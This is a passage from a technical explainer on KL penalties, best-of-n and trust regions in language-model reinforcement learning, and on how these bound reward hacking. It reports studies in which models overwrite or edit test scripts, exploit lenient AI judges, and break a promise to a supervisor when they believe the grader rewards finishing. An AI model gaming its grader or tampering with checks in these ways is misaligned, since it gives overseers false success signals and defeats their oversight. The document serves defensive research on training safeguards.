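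1. Write both terms as sums over responses and take out a factor of −β:
   J(π) = −β Σ π(y) { ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)] − r(y)/β }
2. Write r(y)/β as the logarithm of e^(r(y)/β), and combine the two logarithms:
   J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln { π(y) / [π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)] }
3. The quantities π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities. Call their sum Z, and divide each one by Z to get a proper distribution, π*. The objective becomes
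   J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)
4. The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only if π and π* are identical. The best policy is therefore π* itself:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If β is very large, the factors are all close to 1 and the policy stays close to the reference policy. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring response that the reference policy can produce.

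Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without a penalty this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward. The objective doesn't reward variety, so a language model's best policy would be to always write the single top-scoring text. A KL penalty is therefore useful even if a developer isn't worried about exploits.

They also interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, in which multiplying a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescaling gives an updated probability. Here the reference policy is the prior and e^(r(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence. Subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward leaves π* unchanged and makes each factor e^(r(y)/β) a number between 0 and 1, so we can treat it as the chance that response y passes a test. If someone draws a response from the reference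 policy and reveals only that it passed, Bayes' rule gives π*(y) as the probability that the response was y.

On this reading, β determines how much weight the evidence gets. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the update as modest when the penalty is strong, and as taking the reward to be almost certainly true when the penalty is very weak. The evidence comes from the proxy in both cases, so if the grader overrates an exploit, the update moves towards the exploit just as it would towards a good answer. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing β.

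### An example with three responses

Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point for passing the tests and up to 0.5 more for a fast program. Its honest solutions pass but are too slow for the bonus. It can also edit the test script, which earns full marks for both. Treat each kind of attempt as a single response:

| Response | Probability under the reference policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
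| Honest solution | 0.200 | 1 | 1 |
| Failed attempt | 0.799 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 1.5 | 0 |

With β = 0.2, the factor e^(r/β) is e⁵ ≈ 148 for the honest solution, 1 for the failed attempt and e^7.5 ≈ 1,808 for the exploit. Multiplying these factors by the reference probabilities gives 29.7, 0.8 and 1.8, which add up to Z = 32.3. Dividing by Z gives the best policy, which produces 91.9% honest solutions, 2.5% failed attempts and 5.6% exploits.

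The same calculation for other values of β gives:

| β | Honest | Failed | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20.0% | 79.9% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 64.3% | 34.8% | 0.9% | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 91.9% | 2.5% | 5.6% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| 0.1 | 57.4% | 0.01% | 42.6% | 1.21 | 0.57 | 3.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 1.50 | 0.01 | 6.81 |

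As the penalty gets weaker, the proxy reward keeps rising, but the true reward rises and then collapses. At first, training mostly replaces failed attempts with honest solutions. By β = 0.2 there are hardly any failed attempts left, so almost all further gains in proxy reward come from replacing honest solutions with exploits. The true reward peaks at a β of about 0.20, but a developer who has missed the exploit can't find that value, because doing so requires knowing the exploit's score and frequency.

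The policy settles where all three outcomes have the same penalised reward. At β = 0.2, the exploit is 56 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so its penalty is 0.2 × ln 56 = 0.805, which reduces its reward from 1.5 to 0.695. The honest solution is 4.6 times as likely, and its penalty of 0.305 reduces its reward from 1 to 0.695. A failed attempt gets 0 from the grader, but the KL term adds 0.695 because it has become less likely. The policy therefore can't do better by shifting probability from one outcome to another.

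The exploit overtakes the honest solution when their weights are equal:

0.001 × e^(1.5/β) = 0.2 × e^(1/β)

Dividing gives e^(0.5/β) = 200, so β = 0.5 / ln 200 ≈ 0.094. In general,

β_crossover = (exploit's reward − honest reward) / ln (honest probability / exploit probability)

with both probabilities taken from the reference policy. The crossover is proportional to the exploit's advantage in reward. If the exploit scored 2 instead of 1.5, the crossover would rise to 0.19, and the true reward at β = 0.2 would be 0.57 instead of 0.92. The exploit's rarity matters much less, because it enters through a logarithm. An exploit ten times as rare would lower the crossover only from 0.094 to 0.066.

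A reward model can give an exploit extra points by chance. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) analyse a case with three responses, of which only the first is good. People compare the first with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. Under the standard model of human choices, the bad third response has a 27% chance of winning its one comparison. If it wins, a reward model fitted perfectly to these data would score it infinitely higher than the good one, and no finite β could offset the difference.

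In practice, developers stop fitting the reward model early, which keeps such errors finite. But if the comparisons come from the reference policy's responses, people rarely compare the kinds of responses that the policy rarely produces. The reward model's scores are therefore least reliable for rare responses, including rare exploits.

### A pass/fail grader keeps the reference policy's mix

Now suppose the developer drops the speed bonus, so that the honest solution and the exploit both score 1. Under the best policy, the ratio between them is

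π*(honest) / π*(exploit) = (0.200 / 0.001) × e^((1 − 1)/β) = 200

The exponential factor is 1 whatever β is, so there are 200 honest solutions for every exploit at every strength of penalty. Reducing β increases both at the expense of failed attempts:

| β | Honest | Failed | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20.0% | 79.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 64.7% | 35.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 96.9% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
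| 0.1 | 99.5% | 0.02% | 0.5% |

Li and colleagues describe training to this optimum with a pass/fail grader as a filter. It changes how often the policy's answers pass, but not the mix of answers among those that pass. That helps in this example, where the true reward rises towards 0.995 as the penalty weakens and never collapses. This is consistent with the crossover formula, in which an exploit with no reward advantage never overtakes a more common honest solution.

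The same result is a problem on harder tasks, where exploits can make up a large share of passes. The policy described earlier solved a task in 20 of 1,000 attempts and edited the tests in 10, so exploits will be a third of its passes at every β. If it solved the task only once in 10,000 attempts and edited the tests once in 1,000, exploits would be 10 of every 11 passes. A stronger penalty would make both kinds of pass rarer without reducing the share that are exploits. To reduce that share, the developer has to change the grader or start from a different reference policy.

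### Why training may not reach the optimum

These results all describe the best possible policy under the penalised objective, which a real training run may not reach. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between the developer choosing a bad target and training failing to reach a good one.

Ziegler and colleagues measured the second problem in a task where they knew the reward function, a program that rated how positive a passage was. They estimated the best policy's reward by drawing many passages from the reference policy and weighting each by e^(r/β). After 2 million training passages, their policy still received much less reward than the best policy with the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

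Training can also miss an exploit that the formula includes, because it reinforces only the responses it samples. If the policy exploits once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 61% chance that 500 attempts will contain no exploit. A short run can therefore end with fewer exploits than the optimum has, but it would be risky to rely on this when a run makes millions of attempts.

The pass/fail result also may not hold in real training, which adjusts the policy in small steps. Even on a single prompt, plain gradient steps raise the probability of the more common of two accepted answers faster than that of the less common one. In the example, this would push the ratio above 200 to 1. If the exploit were the more common answer, its probability would grow faster instead.

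A language model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning on one prompt changes its answers to others. Li and colleagues studied this with a network small enough that they could calculate the exact probability of every answer. It learned 64 multiplication problems, and the grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers, and that share would have been the same at the KL-penalised optimum.

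When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, the share fell to 2.5%. When the grader accepted the same wrong answer to every problem, the share averaged 16.0% across ten runs, with a range of 2% to 56%. At three times the learning rate, the share in all ten runs of this second case ended higher than before reinforcement learning, by an average of 60 percentage points.

This difference arises because each problem that rejects a wrong answer trains the network away from that answer on all problems, and each problem that accepts it trains the network toward it. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own parameters, the difference disappeared. The network was tiny, so the numbers won't apply to large models. But the mechanism suggests that an exploit that works on one task may fade during training, while one that works across a whole set of tasks, such as editing a shared test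 script, is more likely to spread.

### A price or a limit

Instead of charging for KL divergence, a developer can set a maximum, B:

maximise E[r(y)] subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ B

For a fixed reward, a KL penalty and a KL budget lead to the same policies. In the three-response example with the speed bonus, a budget of 1.54 nats gives the same policy as a penalty weight of β = 0.2, and a budget of 3.18 nats gives the same policy as β = 0.1. At the optimum, a small increase in the budget raises the proxy reward by β per nat. Going from 1.54 to 3.18 nats raises the proxy reward by 0.21, or 0.13 per nat, which lies between the two values of β, as expected.

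A fixed KL penalty and a fixed KL budget have different effects when the reward changes. The best policy under a penalty depends only on r/β, so if the developer doubles every score, a β of 0.2 acts as 0.1 did before, and the true reward drops from 0.92 to 0.57. A budget of 1.54 nats still gives the same policy as before.

A KL limit also holds when the error in the reward is enormous. If an exploit earned 94,000 points, about the size of the false KernelBench speedup described earlier, a penalty of 0.2 would be negligible and the policy would exploit almost every time. With a limit of 1.54 nats, it could exploit in at most about 31% of attempts. That is still far too many, but this maximum depends only on the limit and the reference policy's exploit rate, so no error in the grader can raise it.

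The simplest way to impose a limit is to stop training when the KL divergence reaches a threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats this as an implicit form of KL penalty, but doesn't expect the Bayesian result to hold exactly in this case.

Another option is to keep the penalty but adjust β during training. Ziegler and colleagues did this because runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy. They chose a target for the KL divergence, such as 6 nats for vivid descriptions and 10 for happy ones, and updated β like this:

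error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9, the error is 0.5. The limit cuts this to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the policy stayed at 9 nats, β would double in 35 updates.

This method makes runs easier to compare, but it also pushes a policy that is below the target up to it. If the policy is at 1.54 nats and the target is 3.18, β falls until the policy reaches 3.18. In the three-response example, this increase raises the exploit rate from 5.6% to 42.6%. A hard limit at 3.18 nats would have the same optimum, but there would be no falling β to push the policy towards the limit, and a developer who saw quality falling could stop early.

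*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method that adjusts β separately for each pair of responses. It applies to direct preference optimization, which trains a model directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

### Best-of-n spends KL divergence without training

A developer can also move away from the reference policy without training anything. Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The responses that survive this selection follow a different distribution from the reference policy's, and the KL divergence between the two is at most

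ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by ranking all possible responses by proxy reward and using u for a response's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If the reference policy has a huge number of possible responses, all of them rare, u for a response sampled from it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws then has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the selected responses, ln n + (n − 1) × E[ln u]. Here E[ln u] is −1/n, which gives the formula.

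Many studies used the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. However many responses the developer draws, the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is its value when selection always returns the better response. The formula gives 3.6 nats for n = 100 and keeps growing with n. It is accurate when the same response is unlikely to come up twice in the n draws, as with long texts.

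In the three-response example with the speed bonus, best-of-n returns an exploit if any of the n draws is one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. It returns a failed attempt only if all n draws are failures, and otherwise an honest solution:

| n | Honest (true reward) | Exploit | KL divergence (nats) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.4% | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.96 | 1.6% | 1.45 | 1.84 |
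| 100 | 0.90 | 9.5% | 1.80 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 63.2% | 4.30 | 5.91 |

The true reward again rises and then falls. But best-of-16 has about the same KL divergence as the penalised policy for β = 0.2 and exploits much less often (1.6% against 5.6%), because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. An exploit that scores 94,000 is no more likely to be selected than one that scores 1.5, since best-of-n selects either one whenever it appears among the samples. The penalised policy gets slightly more proxy reward for its KL divergence, and in this example the extra reward comes from exploits.

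With enough draws, best-of-n still selects the exploit. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) study a version that chooses among the n responses at random, with weights that grow exponentially with the proxy reward. With weights of e^(r/β), this method approaches the KL-penalised optimum as n increases. They found, in theory and in experiments, that smoothing reduces over-optimisation, especially when the proxy is poor. With 1,000 draws in the three-response example, smoothing with β = 0.2 cuts the exploit rate from 63% to about 5%, because the random choice is now between a single exploit and about 200 honest solutions.

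## How often the reference policy already uses the exploit

How well a KL limit protects against an exploit depends on q, the rate at which the reference policy already uses that exploit.

### The most that a KL limit allows

Suppose a developer allows a total KL divergence of D nats, and let p be the exploit rate after training. Three steps give an upper bound on p:

1. Sort all responses into exploits and everything else, and compare only the totals. Ignoring detail can't make two distributions look further apart, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. The divergence between the two exploit rates is therefore at most D:
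   p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ D
2. Separate the logarithms. The left-hand side becomes
   p ln(1/q) + (1 − p) ln[1/(1 − q)] + [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]
   The second term is never negative, and the last bracket is never below −ln 2, its value when p is 1/2.
3. Drop the second term and replace the bracket with −ln 2. This gives p ln(1/q) − ln 2 ≤ D, or

p ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/q)

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) proves this for any event and any two distributions, so it holds for any reward, algorithm or model size.

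With a budget of 1 nat, the bound is 0.245 for an exploit that the reference policy uses once in a thousand attempts, and 0.12 for one that it uses once in a million. Making the exploit a thousand times rarer only halves the bound, because rarity enters through a logarithm, as it does in the crossover formula. Solving the inequality in step 1 exactly gives slightly lower limits:

| Exploit rate before training | Highest possible rate at 1 nat | Highest possible rate at 3 nats | Nats needed to exploit every time |
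|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 77% | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 22% | 53% | 6.9 |
| 0.0001% | 9.5% | 26% | 13.8 |

The last column is ln(1/q), the KL divergence in nats needed to use the exploit every time. Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 10 nats for happy descriptions, which is enough to switch completely to any exploit that the reference policy uses more than once in 22,000 attempts.

These are worst cases. A policy reaches the maximum only if it uses its whole KL budget on the exploit, and training usually uses much of that budget on legitimate improvement. In the three-response example, the best policy at 1.54 nats used the exploit in 5.6% of attempts, although the limit would have allowed 31%.

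The proof by Gerchinovitz and colleagues also covers averages, so the bound holds across a set of tasks if p, q and D are all averages over those tasks. But the average rate can be low even if the reference policy often uses the exploit on a few tasks. Suppose an exploit works on only one task in 100, and the reference policy uses it there 10% of the time. The average rate is only 0.1%. Yet exploiting that task every time requires a KL divergence of just 2.3 nats on the task itself, or 0.023 nats averaged over all 100, so an average limit of 1 nat wouldn't prevent it.

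### Measuring the rate before training

A developer can estimate q by sampling the reference policy on the training prompts and counting how many samples use an exploit, including any exploit that AI attackers have already found.

Small samples easily miss rare exploits. If q is 0.0009, the chance that a developer sees no exploits in 1,000 responses is 0.9991¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 41%. A training run that samples a million responses would contain about 900 exploits, even if training never made the exploit more likely.

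If the exploit doesn't appear in n samples, the developer can still put an upper limit on q, the rate at which the reference policy uses it. The probability of seeing no exploit in n samples is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at q ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper confidence limit, so after 1,000 samples with no exploit, the true rate could still be about 0.3%.

Drawing more samples tightens the KL bound surprisingly little. If 3,000 samples contain no exploits, the reference policy's exploit rate, q, is probably below 0.001, and a KL limit of 1 nat then keeps the trained policy's exploit rate below 24.5%. With 3 million clean samples, the bound falls only to 12%. Sampling is more useful for finding common exploits to fix before training.

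The detector also limits what a developer can measure. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 honest responses, it will show a rate of about 0.1% even when there are no exploits, so someone has to read the flagged cases. A detector for known exploits will miss unknown ones, and a hundred of those, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, would add up to a rate of 0.1%.

### From one attempt in a thousand to most of them

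An experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, shows how far an exploit can spread from a very low starting rate. Researchers trained the model on 992 programming problems. The prompt said that run_tests() would check the solution but didn't show that function, and the model could pass by writing its own version. Before training, it wrote or tried to write its own version in 0.09% of responses. At that rate, the 51,200 responses in the training run would have included only about 46 that used or attempted the exploit.

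The model still found the loophole within about 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. On new problems after training, 79% of its responses passed only the tests it had written itself, and another 14% solved the problem but also replaced the tests. If the starting rate was the same on the new problems, going from 0.09% to 93% required a KL divergence of at least 6.3 nats, and a limit of 1 nat would have kept the rate below about 24%.

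Most of the other methods tested for stopping the exploit relied on a monitor to flag suspicious responses. Training then either penalised those responses or left them out of the update (screening). With a perfect monitor, penalties kept the exploit rate at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%, and neither reduced the model's ability to solve problems honestly. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that the exploit is acceptable and removes it afterwards. Some of its runs ended with few exploits, but in others almost every response used the exploit.

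Imperfect monitors gave less predictable results. A classifier applied to the model's internal activations was only about 80% accurate during training, but penalties based on it eliminated the exploit in every run. Penalties based on a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy left an average exploit rate of 15%, because one run failed. Each comparison used only three runs, so one failure changes the average a lot.

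The penalty for detected exploits in the failed run was too small. A wrong answer in the correct format earned 0.5, a detected exploit also earned 0.5, and an undetected exploit earned 3.5. With 90% detection, an exploit therefore earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, more than a wrong answer without an exploit. If a detected exploit had earned −0.5, the average would have been −0.1.

How often a policy uses an exploit before training doesn't determine how soon the exploit takes over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs, most of them with the same run_tests() loophole, and measured the step at which at least half of the responses were exploits. Some policies with a higher starting rate took much longer to reach that threshold than policies with a lower one. Sampling more responses per prompt made the takeover happen earlier, probably because the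 policy was more likely to discover the exploit early. Putting easy problems first also tended to make it happen earlier, perhaps because the hard problems at the end produced few honest successes to compete with the exploit.

Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that tracks how often each prompt leads to correct answers, exploits and other failures. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they predicted the median takeover step for a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%. Using the simulator to choose the order of problems delayed the takeover by 97% on average. A delay helps if the developer stops training before the takeover, but a longer run could still learn the exploit.

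How often the grader accepts an exploit also matters, because training reinforces an exploit only when the grader accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies AI judges that sometimes accept a meaningless answer to a maths problem, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". It multiplies the starting policy's rate for each such answer by the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. If 4% of responses are a lone "{" and the judge accepts it 63% of the time, a training step with 256 responses will contain about 6.5 rewarded exploits on average.

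Exploits took over in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first exploit to spread was the one with the highest product of the policy's starting rate and the judge's acceptance rate. Ranking exploits by acceptance rate alone would have identified the right one in only 6 of these runs, and by starting rate alone in 2. A developer with many flaws to repair could use the product to decide which to fix first, though it doesn't predict later takeovers by other exploits.

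Lyu and colleagues had to add the exploits to the model's fine-tuning data to get this result. Before that, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained one, or about one in 9,200. The exploits never took hold in the three comparison runs without exploits in the fine-tuning data. Each of those runs had 76,800 responses, enough for about eight exploits at the original rate. None of the runs used a KL penalty, so rarity alone can keep an exploit from taking hold in a short run.

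### Exploits in the fine-tuning data

Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on worked examples from a stronger one. The fine-tuned model usually becomes the reference policy, so any exploits in the examples can raise q.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a number puzzle. The model has to combine numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 to reach a target such as 57. It receives one file for its solution and another that checks the solution, and it can edit both. So it can pass by making the checker accept everything, or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

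The examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 examples that passed the tests, a common way to filter training data. Solutions that cheat can also pass the tests, and about 1.2% of the examples they kept were exploits.

Only two of eight models learned to exploit the checker during reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, several of the others learned to do so within about 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up exploiting it in more than 96% of attempts. Llama-3.1-8B's exploit rate still stayed near zero.

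The examples also influenced which exploit the models used. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the checker. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat without the examples, always changed the target instead.

In another test, the researchers fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them exploits. In all three small models, exploits spread most slowly at 5%. Llama-3.2-3B's final exploit rate was about 80% at every level, while Qwen2.5-3B's was about 19% at 5% and roughly 50% at 10% and 20%.

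They then compared defences on Qwen2.5-7B, the most susceptible model:

| Defence | Exploits | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove exploits before fine-tuning | Near zero throughout | About 78%, the highest of all |
| Penalise exploits during training | Below 20% | Kept improving |
| Forbid tampering in the prompt | Below 20%, and sooner than with penalties | About 40% with mild wording, 0% with strict wording |
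| Inoculation prompting | Near 100% in training, almost none without the instruction | Fell early, then partly recovered |

Filtering worked best here because it lowered the starting rate of exploits before reinforcement learning could amplify it. It requires a reliable check of each example, but only once. The penalty requires a detector throughout training. That detector was easy to build for this puzzle because every exploit involved editing something the model should have left alone, but most real tasks have no such simple sign of an exploit.

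How much a set of examples raises q also depends on whether the model generalises from them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on 13 types of coding exploit and testing them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B both found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3-32B did so in fewer than 5%. The models therefore had very different values of q, despite being about equally able to cheat.

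### A reference policy that has already been through reinforcement learning

A developer who trains a model in several stages may use the model from one stage as the reference policy for the next. If the earlier stage taught the model to exploit graders, the KL penalty will do little to discourage those exploits.

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero illustrate how much the reference policy's exploit rate could matter. R1-Zero is V3 with additional reinforcement learning, and Thaman tested both on the same tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with safety evaluations, reports exploit rates of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, and treats the comparison as suggestive evidence from one model family. With a KL limit of 1 nat, a policy that started at 0.6% could exploit in at most 32% of attempts, and one that started at 13.9% could do so in at most 77%.

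A low exploit rate can also be misleading if the model has learned how the grader works. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for this knowledge while training a 14-billion-parameter coding model with a flawed test suite. At regular intervals, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what flaw in the tests might explain that. Two AI judges scored the answers. The researchers call these three abilities together PRIME.

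The abilities appeared in that order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained reward hacking, with an exploit rate of at least 25%, began only at about step 164. In some cases, the combined score also predicted exploits better than the current exploit rate did. Versions of the model that exploited in fewer than 5% of attempts but had a high score reached an average of 37% twenty steps later. Versions with a current rate of 15–30% but a low score reached only 25%.

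Beigi and colleagues then switched an already exploiting model to an accurate reward. Its exploit rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its PRIME score hardly changed. When they brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, the exploit rate rose to 25% within 22 steps. That increase uses 0.34 nats, so a limit of 1 nat, measured from the model at 3%, wouldn't have prevented it. The study covered only known exploits in coding tasks, but it is a reason not to choose a reference policy by exploit rate alone.

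The OpenAI and Apollo Research experiment on o3 raises another problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, since a model can hack a reward by repeating one learned trick without reasoning about the grader, and a reward-seeking model behaves well if it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

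To measure reward-seeking, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy then follows the grader's preference, the model is reward-seeking. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt, though that would have been simpler, because a capable model might have recognised the test.

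In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then can't finish without it. These are the rates at which two versions of o3, from early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, broke the promise:

| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

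The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Preferences about harmless coding style showed a similar trend, though the evidence was mixed on two of the four main coding tests. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to exploit coding tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted this version's choice between two ways of writing a loop by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

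The o3 results come from one training run, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. If the results hold more generally, a reward-seeking model has no single value of q. If we count the broken promise as the exploit, the late version's q is 9% under one belief and 87% under the other. A policy that always exploits would therefore have a KL divergence from the reference of 2.4 nats under the first belief and only 0.14 under the second.

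A KL penalty can't correct for this, because it compares the trained policy with the reference policy on the same prompt. If the prompt suggests that the grader rewards cheating, a reward-seeking reference policy will cheat too, and the penalty will do little to discourage it. A developer would therefore have to measure q in each new training environment, including with prompts that reveal how the grader works.

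*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account for OpenAI's blog, recommends checking for reward-seeking during training as well as after deployment. Such checks could help a developer choose an earlier version of the model as the reference policy, but the KL penalty would then also discourage the honest skills the model has learned since that version.

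## Trust regions, and how the penalty is computed in practice

Developers often train a language model under both kinds of trust region at once. One limits how far each update moves the policy from where it was just before that update, and the other limits the policy's total drift from the reference policy. The per-update limit by itself does not limit how common an exploit can become.

### Limits on each update

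At each update, the algorithm samples a batch of responses from the current policy, π_old. It gives each response an advantage A, which is its reward minus the average reward. It then estimates how well a changed policy π would do:

E[ (π(y) / π_old(y)) × A(y) ]

The ratio corrects for how much more or less often π would produce the response y than π_old. The estimate becomes unreliable when π moves far from π_old, because the batch then contains few of the responses that π would give. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that large steps based on this estimate can make the model collapse.

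Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a method from 2015, maximises this estimate subject to KL(π_old ‖ π) ≤ d. Suppose d is 0.01 nats. If the policy gives a certain kind of response 10% of the time, one update can raise that to 14.8%. If it gives the response only 0.1% of the time, one update can raise that to 1.35%, more than a thirteenfold increase. The rare response can increase by a larger factor because the old policy comes first in the formula, so the KL divergence averages over the old policy's responses and gives little weight to those it hardly ever gave.

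Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from 2017, replaces the constraint with clipping, which is easier to compute. For each token, let ρ be its probability under π divided by its probability under π_old. PPO maximises

min[ ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ]

where clip moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2 and a token that had a probability of 0.10, this gives:

| Advantage | New probability | ρA | Clipped | PPO's objective | Effect of the next step |
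|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Raises the probability |
| +1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises the probability |
| −1 | 0.05 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 0.15 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers the probability |

The objective doesn't increase when the policy raises a good token's probability above 0.12 or lowers a bad token's below 0.08, but it still corrects a token whose probability has moved the wrong way.

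Clipping limits the policy only loosely. It removes the incentive to move a token's probability ratio beyond the clipping range, but all tokens share the same parameters, so learning on other tokens can still push the ratio out of range. Clipping also applies to each token separately, so a 100-token response could become 1.2¹⁰⁰ (about 80 million) times as likely in one update without any token leaving its range. On the first gradient step after sampling, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. In a run that takes only one step per batch, the learning rate is therefore the main limit on how far the policy moves.

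### Many small steps

Each update starts from a new π_old, so a per-update limit doesn't cap the total change over many updates. Suppose an exploit consists of one token, which the reference policy produces 0.1% of the time, and each update raises its probability by the full 20% that PPO allows. After 34 updates, the exploit rate is 0.001 × 1.2³⁴, or 49%.

None of these updates moves the policy by more than 0.014 nats, and the 34 divergences add up to only about 0.06. Yet the final policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 2.7 nats, because the KL divergences of successive updates don't sum to the overall divergence. TRPO's limit of 0.01 nats per update would let the exploit pass 50% even sooner, after 11 updates. A limit of 1 nat measured from the reference policy would stop it at 22%.

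A per-update limit can still help against exploits. It keeps a single huge, mistaken reward from drastically changing the policy in one update, and it gives developers time to notice a problem and stop the run.

### Estimating KL divergence from samples

Calculating the KL divergence from the reference policy exactly would require adding up a term for every possible response, so developers estimate it from the responses they have already sampled for training. As Lambert describes, they compute the log probability that the policy being trained and the reference policy each give to every token in a response, then add up the differences.

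There are three common formulas for a token's contribution. If δ is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the trained policy, they are:

- k1 = −ln δ
- k2 = ½ (ln δ)²
- k3 = δ − 1 − ln δ

Suppose only two tokens are possible:

| Token | Trained policy | Reference policy | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
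| B | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Average | | | 0.144 | 0.161 | 0.144 |

The true KL divergence is 0.144 nats, so k1 and k3 are right on average and k2 is slightly too high. But k1 takes both positive and negative values, while k3 is never negative and varies less, which is why k3 became popular, especially through GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) warns that this advantage can disappear when the two policies are far apart. If the trained policy rarely produces a token that the reference policy favours, δ is very large, and so is k3.

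### In the reward or in the loss

An estimate that is right on average can still train the policy wrongly, because training uses the estimate's gradient (how it changes as the parameters change), not its value. The gradient depends on where the developer puts the estimate.

If the estimate goes in the reward, the algorithm subtracts it from each response's score as a fixed number, which makes responses with a high penalty less likely. If it goes in the loss (the quantity that training minimises), the algorithm adjusts the parameters to lower the estimate for the responses it has already sampled. The correct gradient is the sum of these two effects, since changing the policy alters both the estimate for each response and how often each response occurs. For k1, the effect through the loss averages to zero, so k1 belongs in the reward and adds only noise if it is put in the loss.

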